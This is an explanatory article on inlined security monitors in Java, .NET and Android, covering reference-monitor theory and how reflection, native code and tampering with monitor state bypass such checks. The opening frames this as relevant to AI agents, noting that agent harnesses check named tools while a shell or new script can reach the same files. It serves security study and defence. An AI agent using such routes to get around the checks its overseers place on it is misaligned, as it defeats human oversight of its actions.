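# How inlined security monitors are bypassed, from Java programs to AI agents

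## What an inlined monitor does and what it takes for granted

An inlined monitor is a security check that a tool inserts into a program. Before running a program from an untrusted source, a user passes it through the tool, which adds code that watches for sensitive operations, such as opening a file or sending data over a network, and halts the program before it breaks a stated rule. Researchers at Cornell University developed a general form of the technique in the late 1990s, and others have since applied it to Java programs, .NET components and Android apps. The monitor fails when the program produces a forbidden effect through a path that has no check, or when it corrupts the data the check relies on. The software around AI agents has a similar weakness. It commonly checks the named tools that a language model may call, but a command shell or a newly written script can reach the same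 files without those tools.

### The reference monitor

The idea behind inlined monitors dates from 1972, when a panel working for the US Air Force studied computers whose users did not all hold clearance for everything stored on them. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes a program to subvert the operating system from within. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed building defences around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do.

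Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must resist tampering, because a program that can alter its guard is effectively unguarded. It must run on every reference, so that no route to a controlled effect avoids the check, a property usually called complete mediation. If some programs escape the mechanism, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works.

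Anderson found that commercial systems of the day failed to meet these standards. On one Honeywell machine, a hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the standards either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

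A conventional reference monitor runs outside the program, typically in the operating system, where memory protection hardware stops the program from tampering with it. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) identified two drawbacks of this separation. The first is slower execution, because the processor has to switch context each time control passes to the monitor. The second, which the paper calls the expressiveness cost, is that policies can cover only events that hand control to the monitor. A request to the operating system does this, but an ordinary call between two parts of a web browser does not. A browser maker therefore can't rely on the operating system to restrict how helper applications use the browser's own resources.

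Erlingsson and Schneider instead merged the monitor into the program. A rewriter takes a program and a policy and produces a new version of the program that contains the checks and any record they need. They built two rewriters, one for Intel x86 machine code and one for Java bytecode, the instruction set that Java compilers produce and the Java virtual machine executes.

### One policy, before and after rewriting

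Take the rule that a program may send nothing over the network once it has read a private file. Erlingsson and Schneider used a version that treats all files alike. A security automaton expresses such a rule as a set of states and the permitted moves between them:

```
                  read private file
   [ start ]  ------------------------>  [ noSend ]

   send:            stay in start        send:            no move, so halt
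   anything else:   stay in start        anything else:   stay in noSend
```

The automaton takes the program's operations as input. *Provably Correct Runtime Monitoring* (Aktug, Dam and Gurov, 2008) defines a security automaton as a triple (Q, δ, q₀), where Q is the set of states, q₀ is the initial state, and δ is a partial function that maps a state and an action to the next state. Here Q = {start, noSend} and q₀ = start. A private read gives δ(start, read) = noSend, and a send before any private read gives δ(start, send) = start. A send after a private read is a violation, so δ(noSend, send) has no value. When the program attempts an action for which δ has no value, the monitor stops it before the action happens.

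*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) introduced security automata to specify exactly the class of policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. A rule that a program must eventually delete its temporary files falls outside that class, because however long the program has been running, it could still delete them later.

Now suppose a program reads a file, shows it to the user and reports to a server:

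```
text = read(file)
show(text)
send(server, report)
```

The rewriter turns it into this, where a plus sign marks each added line:

```
+ privateRead = false          (once, when the program starts)

+ if isPrivate(file): privateRead = true
  text = read(file)
  show(text)
+ if privateRead: halt()
  send(server, report)
```

The variable `privateRead` is the monitor state, meaning what the monitor stores about past operations. False corresponds to start and true to noSend. The monitor sets this flag before the read, as in Erlingsson and Schneider's Java output, so the program never holds the private text while the flag is still false. However, a failed read also sets the flag, and the monitor then blocks later sends unnecessarily. The flag also records only that a read took place, not where the text went, so the monitor would block a report that contained none of the file's text.

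Aktug and colleagues give a less blunt policy that uses two flags, `accessed` and `permission`. Once a program has opened an existing file for reading, it must get the user's approval before each new network connection, and each approval covers only one connection.

To produce the added lines, Erlingsson and Schneider's rewriter first places a copy of the whole automaton in front of every instruction. It then removes from each copy the moves that the next instruction cannot trigger. An addition cannot read a file, for example, so the rewriter removes the "read" move from the copy in front of it. In most places this leaves no moves, and the rewriter turns any remaining ones into ordinary code. In their Java example, it adds two instructions before the file read, which store the new state, and three before the network write, which load the state, test it and call the failure routine.

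### Where the check goes

The pseudocode uses call-site checks, which sit in the calling program next to each sensitive call. The rewriter could instead use a callee-site check, placed at the entry of `send` so that it runs for every caller. The choice between the two matters a good deal for bypasses.

Vanoverberghe and Piessens (2008), in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, put the checks at call sites in programs written in the bytecode of Microsoft's .NET platform. Their rewriter scans each method of the untrusted program for calls to methods on the policy writer's list and replaces each call with a block of code. The block copies the arguments into fresh local variables, passes them to a policy routine, and makes the original call only if that routine allows it. It then passes the result, or the error if the call failed, to two further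 policy routines. No other code writes to the fresh variables, so the check and the real call receive the same values. The rewriter also has to correct every jump in the method, because the inserted block shifts the instructions.

You cannot always tell from a call site which method will run. In object-oriented languages, that may depend on the object the method is called on, which is known only at run time. A call written against a general type can therefore run a sensitive method of a more specific one. .NET also has delegates, variables that hold a set of methods. The program can change the set as it runs, and invoking the delegate calls every method in it. Vanoverberghe and Piessens extend their rewriter to handle both cases, but they concede that complete mediation is much harder to achieve at call sites than inside the sensitive methods.

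They accept the difficulty because callee-site checks have problems of their own. The rewriter must modify the platform's libraries, which is impossible if a phone stores them in read-only memory or if a third party does the rewriting. A callee-site check also runs for every caller, including trusted library code that needs the same operation. For example, a policy may let a program call a logging routine that writes to disk but forbid the program to write to disk directly. A check at the program's own call sites can easily make that distinction, while a check inside the file-writing method has to identify the caller.

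Java's Security Manager, a built-in access control system whose checks sat inside the platform's own methods, shows how much work that can take. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley), the proposal that permanently disabled it in Java 24, counts over 1,000 methods that had to check for permission and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges. Getting the current local time required raised privileges, for example, because the library had to read a time-zone file that the application might have no right to open. Almost nobody switched the system on, and its maintainers decided the protection was not worth the upkeep.

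Both placements remain in use. Mullan and Buckley's appendix contains a small call-site rewriter, a program that edits Java classes as they load so that every call to the method that shuts down the virtual machine raises an error instead. It recognises the call by its class, name and argument type. They offer it to applications that want to block unwanted shutdowns, not as a defence against hostile code. The search engine Elasticsearch puts its checks in the callee. Its code documentation, Elastic's *All Classes and Interfaces*, describes one check for each Java platform method that Elastic wants to instrument, and Elastic's *Creating classic plugins* explains that a plugin may call those methods only if its module holds the matching entitlement. A proposal for Apache Solr, another search engine, would intercept Java's platform methods in a similar way, but by default it would warn rather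 than block.

### What inlining buys, and at what price

The largest benefit of inlining a monitor is that its checks have more information. Inside the program, a check can examine the actual file object, the address passed to a send, or the class of the calling code, while a monitor at the operating system boundary receives a block of bytes and a number that identifies an open file. *Security-Policy Monitoring and Enforcement with JavaMOP* (Hussein, Meredith and Roşu) gives this richer set of events as a main motivation for the approach. *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode* (Dam and Lundblad, 2018) adds the practical reasons that the program and its monitor need not package data to send back and forth, and that nobody has to maintain a modified virtual machine or library. The last reason may matter most for software on phones, where the person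 who wants the policy often cannot change the underlying system.

An inlined monitor's overhead depends heavily on how often the checked operation occurs. Erlingsson and Schneider rebuilt the Java 1.1 Security Manager as an inlined monitor and found no statistical difference in overhead from the original. Erlingsson and Schneider (2000), in *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection*, later found that an inlined version of Java's access control, which decides by examining the chain of callers, was competitive with the one inside the virtual machine. Hussein and colleagues put the overhead of their tool at 10 percent or less. Those figures concern method calls, whereas the x86 rewriter had to guard every indirect memory access. With those guards, a memory-intensive test program took about 3.6 times as long as the original, and a program computing checksums took about 1.4 times as long.

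Inlining also shifts enforcement of the policy, in effect, from the operating system to the rewriter, so a mistake in the rewriter becomes a security hole in every program it produces. The rewriter therefore has to meet Anderson's requirement of being small enough to verify. Erlingsson and Schneider's Java tool looks good by that measure, with about 4,200 lines for reading, simplifying and compiling the policy, plus an assembler and disassembler of a kind that any Java system already has to trust. Hussein and colleagues use a general-purpose compiler to insert the monitor and assume that the compiler is correct. Dam and Lundblad try to avoid relying on the rewriter by shipping each rewritten program with a proof that the recipient's device can check, so the device would reject a program from a faulty or dishonest rewriter.

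### What protects the flag

An outside monitor keeps its records in memory that the program cannot access, while an inlined monitor keeps `privateRead` in the same memory as the untrusted program. The program could bypass the policy if it could set `privateRead` back to false or jump straight to the send, skipping the check before it.

Java itself provides most of the defence. Bytecode is type-safe, so a program can reach a variable only through its declared name and type, and cannot write to a made-up memory address. The virtual machine's bytecode verifier checks that a class follows these rules before it runs. The rewriter gives the monitor's state variable a name and type that the original program cannot use. The program also cannot skip the check by jumping into the middle of the added code, because Java programs can jump only to labelled instructions and the rewriter puts no labels there.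 Dam and Lundblad store the state in a static field, a variable that belongs to a class rather than to any one object, and make the class final so that no other class can extend it. A simple scan of the program for instructions that write to that field then shows whether anything but the monitor can change it.

Machine code offers none of this. An x86 instruction can write to any address the process owns, and a jump can land in the middle of an instruction, where the processor will read the remaining bytes as a different instruction. To solve this, Erlingsson and Schneider's rewriter enforces a basic policy before any policy the user supplies. It inserts a check before every write, branch, call and return to confine writes to the program's own data and jumps to legitimate targets. They argue that this suffices by supposing that some instruction is the first to subvert the monitor. That instruction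 must be a write or a transfer of control, so there is a check immediately before it. Since nothing had subverted the monitor yet, the check ran and would have stopped the instruction.

The argument assumes the program behaves in ways that the rewriter does not verify. The x86 tool accepts only programs compiled with gcc, which do not modify their own code and which declare their variables and jump targets. It also skips checks on memory accesses through one register, because gcc guarantees that the register points to a valid place on the stack. Skipping these checks saves time but requires trusting the compiler, which Erlingsson and Schneider call "a questionable trade-off". They also found that MiSFIT, an existing tool for the same kind of memory protection, saved a register on the stack where the write being checked could sometimes overwrite it.

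### Five assumptions

The designers stated several limits. Erlingsson and Schneider required Java policies to forbid reflection, through which a program picks the method to call by name while it runs, and the loading of new classes during execution. Aktug and colleagues, and Dam and Lundblad, leave reflection out of their models because it makes sensitive calls impossible to recognise. Vanoverberghe and Piessens prove complete mediation, and that rewriting doesn't change the behaviour of obedient programs, for a simplified .NET without multiple threads (strands of execution that run side by side in one program). Their proof also covers only calls to the methods on the policy writer's list. No proof about the rewriter can show that this list includes every way of sending data, because that depends on the platform.

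An inlined monitor enforces its policy only if all of the following hold:

1. All the code that runs has passed through the rewriter.
2. The rewriter recognises every sensitive operation in the code it processes.
3. The program cannot alter the monitor state or jump past a check.
4. Other threads do not interfere between a check and the operation it guards.
5. The list of sensitive operations covers every route to the effect that the policy forbids.

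## Reflective calls: Java rewriters and the limits that Java and Android later set

A rewriter that puts its checks at call sites recognises a sensitive operation by the method named in the call. Java's reflection also lets a program choose which method to call while it runs, using a name held in a variable. Such a reflective call can open a file or send data without containing the sensitive method's name. Reflection can also read and write variables, including those where the monitor keeps its records.

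### How a reflective call works

An ordinary call in bytecode names the target's class, method and argument types. A reflective call splits this information across three steps. The program first passes the name of a class, as text, to a library routine, which returns an object representing the class. It then passes the name of a method to that object and gets back an object representing the method. Finally, it passes the method object and the arguments to a library routine called `invoke`, and the virtual machine runs the method.

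Suppose the file-then-send program makes its last call this way. After rewriting, it looks like this, with a plus sign again marking each added line:

```
+ if isPrivate(file): privateRead = true
  text = read(file)
  show(text)
  c = findClass(className)
  m = findMethod(c, methodName)
  invoke(m, server, report)
```

The rewriter guarded the read because `read` is on its list. It added nothing to the last three lines because none of the routines they name is on the list. If the two variables hold the names of the class and method that send data, the program sends the report while `privateRead` is true.

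Reading the variables in advance doesn't solve the problem, because they are ordinary text, and the name may come from the user or a remote server, as Ling, Liu and colleagues point out in *Prison Break of Android Reflection Restriction and Defense*. A cruder method is to search the program for suspicious names. Li, Bissyandé and colleagues did this in *Accessing Inaccessible Android APIs* to find out how many Android apps used unofficial methods. They extracted the constant strings from each of 23,666 apps and matched them against the names of those methods. This is a sensible way to survey developers who aren't hiding anything, but a program can easily evade the search by assembling a name from fragments as it runs.

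Many legitimate programs use reflection. Li and colleagues describe Phonejoy, an app for Bluetooth game controllers, which looked up Android's pairing method by name because Google had left it out of the developer library. This let the app connect to a controller without sending the user through the system's pairing screen. Developers also use reflection to check whether a phone's version of Android has a particular method before calling it. So a monitor can't treat reflection as a sign of malice, and banning it will break some ordinary software.

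### Reaching the monitor's own records

The reflection library handles fields, the variables that belong to a class or object, in much the same way as methods. The Java coding rules from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University include a short example that prints the name and value of every field in an object. Before reading the non-public fields, the code calls `setAccessible`, a library method that switches off Java's usual access check. Another call can then write a new value to a field. A program could use these calls to set `privateRead` back to false and then send data through a fully guarded call.

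This bypasses most of the flag's protections in Java. The rewriter gives the flag a name that the original program doesn't use, but a program that can list a class's fields doesn't need to know the name beforehand. Dam and Lundblad's scan looks for instructions that write to the field, so it misses reflective writes, which appear in the bytecode as calls to a library method. Their other precaution, making the class final, doesn't help either.

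Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold (2023), Java maintainers at Oracle, illustrate the general problem in their draft proposal *Integrity by Default* with a counter that must always be even. Its class stores the number in a private field and offers only two ways to change it, adding two and subtracting two. Anyone reading the class would conclude that the number can't be odd, but code outside the class can use reflection to make it odd. Pressler et al. consider it impractical to rule this out, because you would have to examine every class in the program and every class that it loads later. According to Inside Java Newscast's *Integrity by Default*, any code on the class path (the set of locations from which Java loads an application's classes) could change any private field from 1998 to 2017. Erlingsson and Schneider built their Java rewriter near the start of that period.

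### Refusing programs that use reflection

The simplest repair is to reject any program that calls the reflection library. A rewriter can find all of these calls because they are ordinary calls with fixed names. Rejecting the program protects both the send and the flag, and adds very little trusted code. Erlingsson and Schneider's rule that Java policies must forbid reflection has this effect.

The rewriter still needs a complete list of the library's entry points, which include more than `invoke`. SEI's list of methods that need care includes those that create objects or read and write fields, along with three "field updater" classes from Java's concurrency library. *JEP 500* (Pressler and Buckley, 2025) discusses another entry point, which turns a reflected field into a handle for writing to it.

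If a rewriter refuses programs that use reflection, the user can't run them. Ling and colleagues analysed 100,000 Android apps and found 5,531 that used reflection, or about one in eighteen. They counted only lookups that can reach non-public members, not the lookup for public methods that Phonejoy used, so the full share must be higher. The problem might be worse on servers. Pressler and Buckley mention libraries for dependency injection, unit testing and turning stored data back into objects, many of which depend on reflection.

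### Checking the target at run time: I-ARM-Droid

The name in a reflective call may be unknown when the rewriter runs, but it must be set before the call happens, so a check just before the call can examine the real target. *I-ARM-Droid* (Davis, Sanders and colleagues, 2012) described how to do this for Android apps.

Their rewriter works on Dalvik bytecode, the instruction set of the virtual machine that Android used at the time. The user lists the methods to control by their full signatures and writes Java code to run in place of each one. For each listed method, the tool generates one replacement method, called a stub, and redirects every matching call in the app to it. The stub receives the original object and arguments, so it can check a network address, for example, and make the real call only if the policy allows it. Because all calls to a listed method share one stub, the app's size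 grows with the number of listed methods, not the number of calls.

An app can also reach a sensitive method by defining its own class that extends a platform class and inherits the method. To cover this case, the tool generates a "wedge" class, inserts it between the app's class and the platform's, and puts the check there.

Reflection then needs no new machinery, because `invoke` can go on the list like any other method. Its stub receives the method object, which identifies the target. In the running example the rewriter would replace the last line and add one routine:

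```
  c = findClass(className)
  m = findMethod(c, methodName)
+ checkedInvoke(m, server, report)

+ checkedInvoke(m, args):
+     if m is invoke: apply checkedInvoke to the call inside args
+     if m is read and isPrivate(args): privateRead = true
+     if m is send and privateRead: halt()
+     return invoke(m, args)
```

The routine needs the first test because a program may use reflection to call `invoke` itself. The outermost call is then to a harmless library routine, so checking only that call is not enough, and Davis and colleagues note that the solution has to be recursive. The second test keeps the record accurate, because if a reflective read left `privateRead` false, a later send would be allowed.

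Davis and colleagues described this design but did not build it. Their prototype detects and blocks reflective calls. A year later, *RetroSkeleton* (Davis and Chen, 2013) implemented the run-time check. Its handler for `invoke` compares the resolved method with the policy's list, runs the matching handler if there is one, and otherwise makes the call as the app requested. It also handles reflection called through reflection.

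Both systems add little runtime overhead. On a phone of the period, a million calls to a text-building method took 680 milliseconds in the original app and 790 after rewriting, or about 0.1 microseconds extra per call. The stub in that test only passed the call along, so a reflective call that also has to search the policy's list would take somewhat longer. I-ARM-Droid's signatures for 60 methods added about 13 kilobytes of code to each app. Some of the stubs may never run, but Davis and colleagues warn that a tool that permits reflection may be unable to tell which ones it can leave out.

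Davis and Chen tested RetroSkeleton on 1,119 apps chosen at random from Google Play. With a policy that controls network access, the tool rewrote 1,092 apps, and 1,086 of those started and ran. The other 27 contained native code with scrambled names, a problem unrelated to reflection. A policy that upgrades web connections to encrypted ones did worst, with 1,043 apps running, mainly because the tool sometimes replaced constructors in a way that produced bytecode Android's verifier rejected.

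These results show that most apps still run after rewriting. They are weaker evidence that no calls bypass the monitor, because the tests launched each app, simulated some use and confirmed that at least one handler ran. Ordinary apps have no reason to hide their calls, and the results don't include an app that tried to.

A check on `invoke` also leaves the flag exposed unless the list covers reflective field writes, with a stub that refuses writes to the monitor's fields. Davis and colleagues raise a related worry, that an app might tamper with the stored policy, and suggest keeping the policy in a separate trusted app that gives the rewritten app read-only access. This works for rules, which the monitor only reads, but not for `privateRead`, which the monitor must change. The monitor's code runs inside the app with the same rights, so giving it write access would give the app write access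 too.

### Checking in the callee

A check at the entry of `send` works however the caller names the method. The virtual machine runs the same method body for ordinary and reflective calls, so the check runs in both cases, and there is no need to unwrap nested calls. The drawback, as Vanoverberghe and Piessens noted, is that someone has to modify the platform's libraries. AppGuard, another Android tool, also uses callee-site checks.

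The check still has to consult a record, which reflection can still change. Java's Security Manager put its checks in the callee and also checked calls to `setAccessible`, so that only callers with a specific permission could open private fields. SEI describes an attack on Java 7 that bypassed this check. An internal class in Java's windowing toolkit had a public method that found any field by name, made it accessible and returned it. The method did this with the platform's own raised privileges, so the permission check passed regardless of the caller. Malicious code used this method, along with other flaws, to disable the security manager.

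After that, the checks in the platform's methods remained but had no effect, since they typically test permission only if a security manager is active. The attack worked because a trusted routine used its own authority on a name supplied by untrusted code. For the same reason, a run-time check has to unwrap nested reflective calls.

### Java after the Security Manager

Java's maintainers announce major changes in numbered documents called JDK (Java Development Kit) Enhancement Proposals, or JEPs. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) marked the Security Manager for removal, and JEP 486 permanently disabled it in JDK 24. Mullan and Buckley give its upkeep as one reason. They add that few applications switched it on, that most of those granted all permissions to their code, and that hardly anyone reacted when Java 17 began to print warnings about its use. They also argue that most attacks now arrive as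 malicious data fed to trusted code, and that the Security Manager does little to stop them. For untrusted code, they recommend containers, hypervisors and the operating system's own restrictions.

Some users objected. Lothar Kimmeringer complained on the project's mailing list of finding no replacement for the check that controls whether code may shut down the virtual machine. An operating system feature was the only substitute offered for the check that controls which other programs an application may start. Kimmeringer wrote that relying on it would destroy the platform independence that had been the reason for choosing Java. Bateman (2024), a Java maintainer, recommended the call-site rewriter in JEP 486's appendix, but it matches direct calls to the shutdown method and so would miss a reflective one. Mullan and Buckley write that truly malicious code had "innumerable ways to bypass"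 the Security Manager's own interception of calls.

An inlined monitor can no longer rely on the permission check on `setAccessible`, which used to keep reflection away from private fields wherever a security manager was running. If monitor code still calls Java's old access controller to check a permission, the controller now always denies it. Mullan and Buckley chose denial because automatic approval could leave an application running insecurely without anyone noticing.

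#### Modules

Java's present defence against reflection is the module, a group of packages that declares which of them outside code may use. Reflection from outside a module can't reach its private members unless the module opens their package. *JEP 403* (Buckley and Reinhold, 2021) describes how this protection was extended to the JDK's own internals, some of which hold cryptographic keys or can define new classes in a class loader of the caller's choosing. From JDK 9 to JDK 15, reflection on the older internals worked but produced a warning. JDK 16 refused it by default, and JDK 17 removed the setting that let users restore the earlier behaviour.

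Modules help a monitor whose checks and records sit inside the platform's libraries, because a module boundary now separates those records from the program. They don't automatically help an inlined monitor, which is on the program's side of that boundary. Pressler and Buckley explain that `setAccessible` still succeeds when the caller and the field belong to the same module. Everything on the class path shares one unnamed module, so if a user rewrites an ordinary class-path program today, `privateRead` is as exposed as it would have been in 1999.

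A rewriter could put the monitor in a separate module and keep its package closed, which Pressler and colleagues note would protect their even counter. The inserted checks would then call routines that the module exports. The untrusted program could call them too, so each routine would have to be safe to call at any time. A routine that records a private read is safe, since an extra call only makes the policy stricter, but one that records the user's approval, as the policy of Aktug and colleagues requires, is unsafe because the program could record an approval the user never gave. The module would have to ask the user and store the answer in a single step.

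Pressler and colleagues want to stop libraries from breaking a program's integrity without the consent of the application's developer. The developer can override the protection in the command that starts the program or in the manifest, a file of settings packed inside the program's archive. Trusting the developer is reasonable when the danger comes from a careless library, but an inlined monitor guards against the application itself, which arrives with its own manifest. Whoever rewrites the program therefore also has to remove the overrides from the manifest and control the launch command.

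An older bypass route remains partly open through `sun.misc.Unsafe`, an internal class whose methods can write to memory without safety checks. Buckley and Reinhold left it available because parts of it had no standard replacement. In JDK 24, Java's maintainers began to remove its methods that can change final fields. Until they finish, a rewriter has to guard the class as carefully as the reflection library.

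#### Final fields

Java programmers mark a field final when its value should never change once set. Since JDK 5, reflection has been able to change final fields in ordinary objects, to support libraries that rebuild objects from stored data. Pressler and Buckley call that decision a poor choice in retrospect. JDK 26 permits such a change only if the field's package is open to the code making it and the launch settings give that code's module permission. For now, a violation produces a warning, at most one per module, and the change still takes effect. A later release will throw an exception instead, and users can already turn on that behaviour with an option.

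Buckley (2026) describes the change as the first of three proposals on final fields. JDK 27, which Oracle scheduled for September 2026, does not include the stricter default. Aboullaite (2026) lists four finished features in that version, none of which concerns final fields: smaller object headers, a default garbage collector, the removal of secrets from diagnostic recordings and quantum-resistant encryption.

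Even the strict version would leave `privateRead` unprotected, because the flag has to change and so can't be final. It would protect the parts of a monitor that don't change. For example, if a monitor keeps its flag in a separate object and reaches it through a final field, a program could no longer replace that object with a new one whose flag is still false.

#### Native code

Native code is machine code, usually compiled from C, that runs alongside the Java program. OpenJDK's *JEP 472* (2023) explains that native code can read and write Java fields and call methods without access checks, so module boundaries and final fields don't protect against it. Since JDK 24, Java prints a warning when a program loads a native library or links a method to one, unless the launch settings allow it. A later release will throw an exception by default.

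The warning alone doesn't protect a monitor, because the library still loads. Someone who runs untrusted code can already set a launch option that blocks unapproved native access instead. Before JDK 24, if a user had enabled native access for some modules, any other module that used Java's newer interface for native code got an exception. JDK 24 reduced that exception to a warning to treat the old and new interfaces alike, so anyone who relied on the exception now has to set the option.

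### Android's restrictions on hidden interfaces

On Android, reflection can also reach the methods that are on the phone but missing from the library developers compile against. Some of these methods belong to packages reserved for system apps, and others carry a marker that hides them, often because their designers consider them unstable. Li and colleagues counted 516 hidden methods in API level 4 (Android 1.6) and 5,008 in API level 23 (Android 6). Google Play tolerated apps that used reflection to call such methods. A policy writer who works from the public documentation could easily leave out a hidden method that has the same effect as a listed one.

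Android 9 introduced a check on reflective access to these methods and fields. Ling and colleagues describe five conditions, any one of which is enough for the request to succeed:

- Android's list marks the method or field as harmless.
- The caller is part of the platform, which Android judges by how the caller's class was loaded.
- The device's enforcement setting permits it, as it does when the app is in debug mode.
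- The method or field is on an exemption list meant for pre-installed apps.
- The method or field is on an intermediate list, and the app targets an Android version old enough to use it.

If none applies, Android raises an error as if the method did not exist, and an app that doesn't handle the error crashes. In effect, the platform resolves the target at run time and checks it against a list, as RetroSkeleton does.

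Ling and colleagues found that apps could defeat the check. It runs in the Android Runtime, the software that executes the app's code, and each app has its own copy in its own memory. The Linux kernel's sandbox keeps apps out of one another's memory but does not stop an app from changing its own. An app could therefore alter the data that the check consults or the machine code that performs it. Type safety prevents this in a pure Java monitor by keeping the guarded program from writing to the monitor's data and code. The Android check also looked only at the immediate caller, so an app could get the platform's own reflection code to make the request for it. Ling and colleagues identified three new ways around the restrictions in addition to two that others had published, and at least one worked on every phone they tested, all running Android 9 or 10.

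They build a repair for each weakness. To identify the caller, their version of Android follows the chain of calls back past every reflection method until it reaches the code that started the request. To protect the check's data and code, it makes the relevant memory unwritable in a way that the app can't reverse. It has to lock the memory after the runtime finishes setting itself up and before any of the app's code runs. The hardware protects memory only in blocks of 4 kilobytes, so they surround each of the two protected variables with padding to keep other data out of its block. This takes up 16 kilobytes in total.

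To see whether the changes broke anything, Ling and colleagues ran the 5,531 apps that used reflection on a modified phone and an unmodified one. On both phones, 4,124 apps worked, 678 crashed and 414 were too old to install. Another 162 crashed only on the unmodified phone and 153 only on the modified one. Judging by the crash logs, the crashes came from bugs and compatibility problems unrelated to the defence. None of the apps that crashed had tried to reach a protected method or field, and Ling and colleagues believe the same is true of the 4,124 that worked, so the trial tested compatibility but not whether the defence catches attacks. To test that, they used their own app, which tried all five bypasses and failed each time. The defence requires changes to Android's kernel, framework and runtime, so a phone maker could adopt it, but a rewriter that handles only the app could not.

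## Native code in Android apps: Aurasium, AppGuard and Boxify

Like a Java program, an Android app can include native code alongside the bytecode that a rewriter processes. Native code can make system calls to open a file or a network connection without calling any Java method, and it can overwrite the monitor's memory. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers presented four tools that each put the check in a different place. In 2015, Boxify ran the whole app in a process with no permissions and kept the monitor outside that process.

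### Two kinds of code in one process

Android gives each app its own Linux user ID and process. At the time of these tools, the Dalvik virtual machine ran the app's bytecode in that process. The process also holds native libraries. Some come with Android, and developers include others in their apps, often because they want a fast game engine or already have a library written in C. Through the Java Native Interface, a Java method can run a function in a native library, and that function can call Java methods and change Java fields.

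Suppose a rewriter has guarded every Java method that reads files or sends data, and the file-then-send program comes with a native library. The library can make Linux system calls directly to open the private file and then a network connection. None of the guarded methods runs, so `privateRead` stays false and nothing stops the send. The program can also read the file through a guarded method and then have the library overwrite the flag in memory with false. Type safety doesn't prevent this because it applies only to bytecode.

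Native code can also remove the check itself. *Going Native* (Afonso, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) explains that native code can find a Java method's bytecode in memory and replace it. Android initially makes some of that memory read-only, but a process can ask the kernel to make its own memory writable. Ling and colleagues had to change Android's kernel to stop apps from doing this to the hidden-interface check.

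Android's own permission checks still work against native code because they run outside the app. The kernel checks whether an app may use the network, and system services in separate processes check most other requests, such as those for contacts or location. Both go by the app's user ID, so they apply equally to Java and native code. But the permissions are broad. An app with the Internet permission may connect to any server, while an inlined monitor might limit it to one. If native code gets past the monitor, the app regains everything its Android permissions allow.

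### Four places for the check

A request from an app's Java code passes through several layers on its way to the system:

```
  the app's bytecode                   I-ARM-Droid replaces calls here
  Android's Java library               AppGuard redirects methods here
  Android's C++ libraries
  the C library                        Aurasium intercepts functions here
  -----------------------------------  edge of the app's process
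  Linux kernel and system services     Android checks permissions here
```

Native code can call into any of these layers or call the kernel directly. A check in a lower layer therefore covers more routes, but native code can modify the memory that holds everything above the dashed line. The fourth tool, Dr. Android and Mr. Hide, puts its monitor in a separate app.

I-ARM-Droid's stubs can examine reflective calls, but its rewriter can't analyse native code. When it finds native code in an app, it stops and notifies the user. This is safe, but the user gets no protected version of the app.

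#### AppGuard: redirecting methods inside the virtual machine

Backes, Gerling and colleagues (2013), in *AppGuard*, wanted a callee-site check but couldn't modify Android's libraries, which are read-only on an ordinary phone. Instead, they redirected method calls within the app's own memory. Dalvik keeps a record in memory for each method, with a pointer to the method's instructions. When the app starts, AppGuard finds the record of each sensitive method and overwrites the pointer with the address of a guard routine. It saves the old pointer so that the guard can run the real method if the policy allows the call.

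Every call that goes through the method's record now reaches the guard, including reflective calls and calls to Java methods from native code. The rewriter doesn't need to find any call sites, so it works on apps whose developers have obfuscated the code. It adds only a loader of about 3.7 kilobytes, whatever the size of the app. The rewriter inserts a new parent class above the class that Android creates when it starts the app, so that the loader runs first. The loader fetches the policies from a separate package, so the user can change them without rewriting the app again.

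AppGuard can enforce detailed rules because its guard receives the original Java objects. Backes and colleagues used it to limit a weather app to its own servers and to return a fake result when an older version of the Twitter app, which uploaded users' address books, asked for contacts. They also guarded a method inside an encryption app so that the app rejected weak passphrases. AppGuard can keep state too, and they mention blocking Internet access after an app has read contacts or calendar entries, much like the file-then-send rule.

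AppGuard also offers a finer-grained alternative to the `privateRead` flag. The monitor can withhold a phone number from the app and return a meaningless token instead. When the app passes the token to an approved method, the monitor substitutes the real number. A messaging app could hash each contact's number this way and check which contacts use the service without ever holding the numbers.

These protections can fail if the app's native code tampers with the monitor or reads its data. AppGuard installs its guards by using native code to overwrite Dalvik's pointers, and an app's own native code could write the old pointers back. It could also read the real phone number, since the monitor stores it in the same process. AppGuard blocks reflective access to the monitor's classes, but this doesn't stop native code, and AppGuard can't intercept the system calls that native code makes. Backes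 and colleagues acknowledge that native code can disable the monitor. They considered blocking all untrusted native libraries but judged it impractical, so AppGuard warns the user instead, much as Java now does when a program loads an unapproved native library.

They also admit a gap that an app could exploit without native code. The app could contain its own version of part of Android's Java library and directly call the layers below the guarded methods. A monitor can prevent this only if it also guards those lower layers.

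#### Aurasium: intercepting the C library

*Aurasium* (Xu, Saïdi and Anderson, 2012) puts its checks in the C library, the lowest layer inside the process. Java code can download a file in several ways, for example, but all of them end in the library's `connect` function, which makes the system call to open the connection. Guarding a few C library functions therefore covers many Java methods, including any the policy writer doesn't know about.

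Android's libraries share one copy of the C library and find its functions through tables of addresses. When the app starts, Aurasium replaces the addresses of the functions it monitors with those of its own routines. A library that calls `connect` then reaches Aurasium's routine first. This works for Java code because the Java library eventually calls Android's C++ libraries, which use the same tables. It also catches native code that calls the C library through these tables. Aurasium also guards reflective calls and field writes, to keep apps from altering the Java part of its policy code.

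However, native code can restore the old addresses, change Aurasium's code or data, or make system calls without using the C library, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Aurasium can still detect the app's first attempt to load a native library of its own and ask the user what to do, because Android always starts an app in Java code and Aurasium runs before any of it. Refusing every library would crash legitimate apps, while trying to tell good libraries from bad ones would lead to an arms race like the one between antivirus companies and malware authors. In the slides for their conference talk, Xu and colleagues called the interception "almost non-bypassable" for Java code, and said that they had already seen native code in circulation that could get around it.

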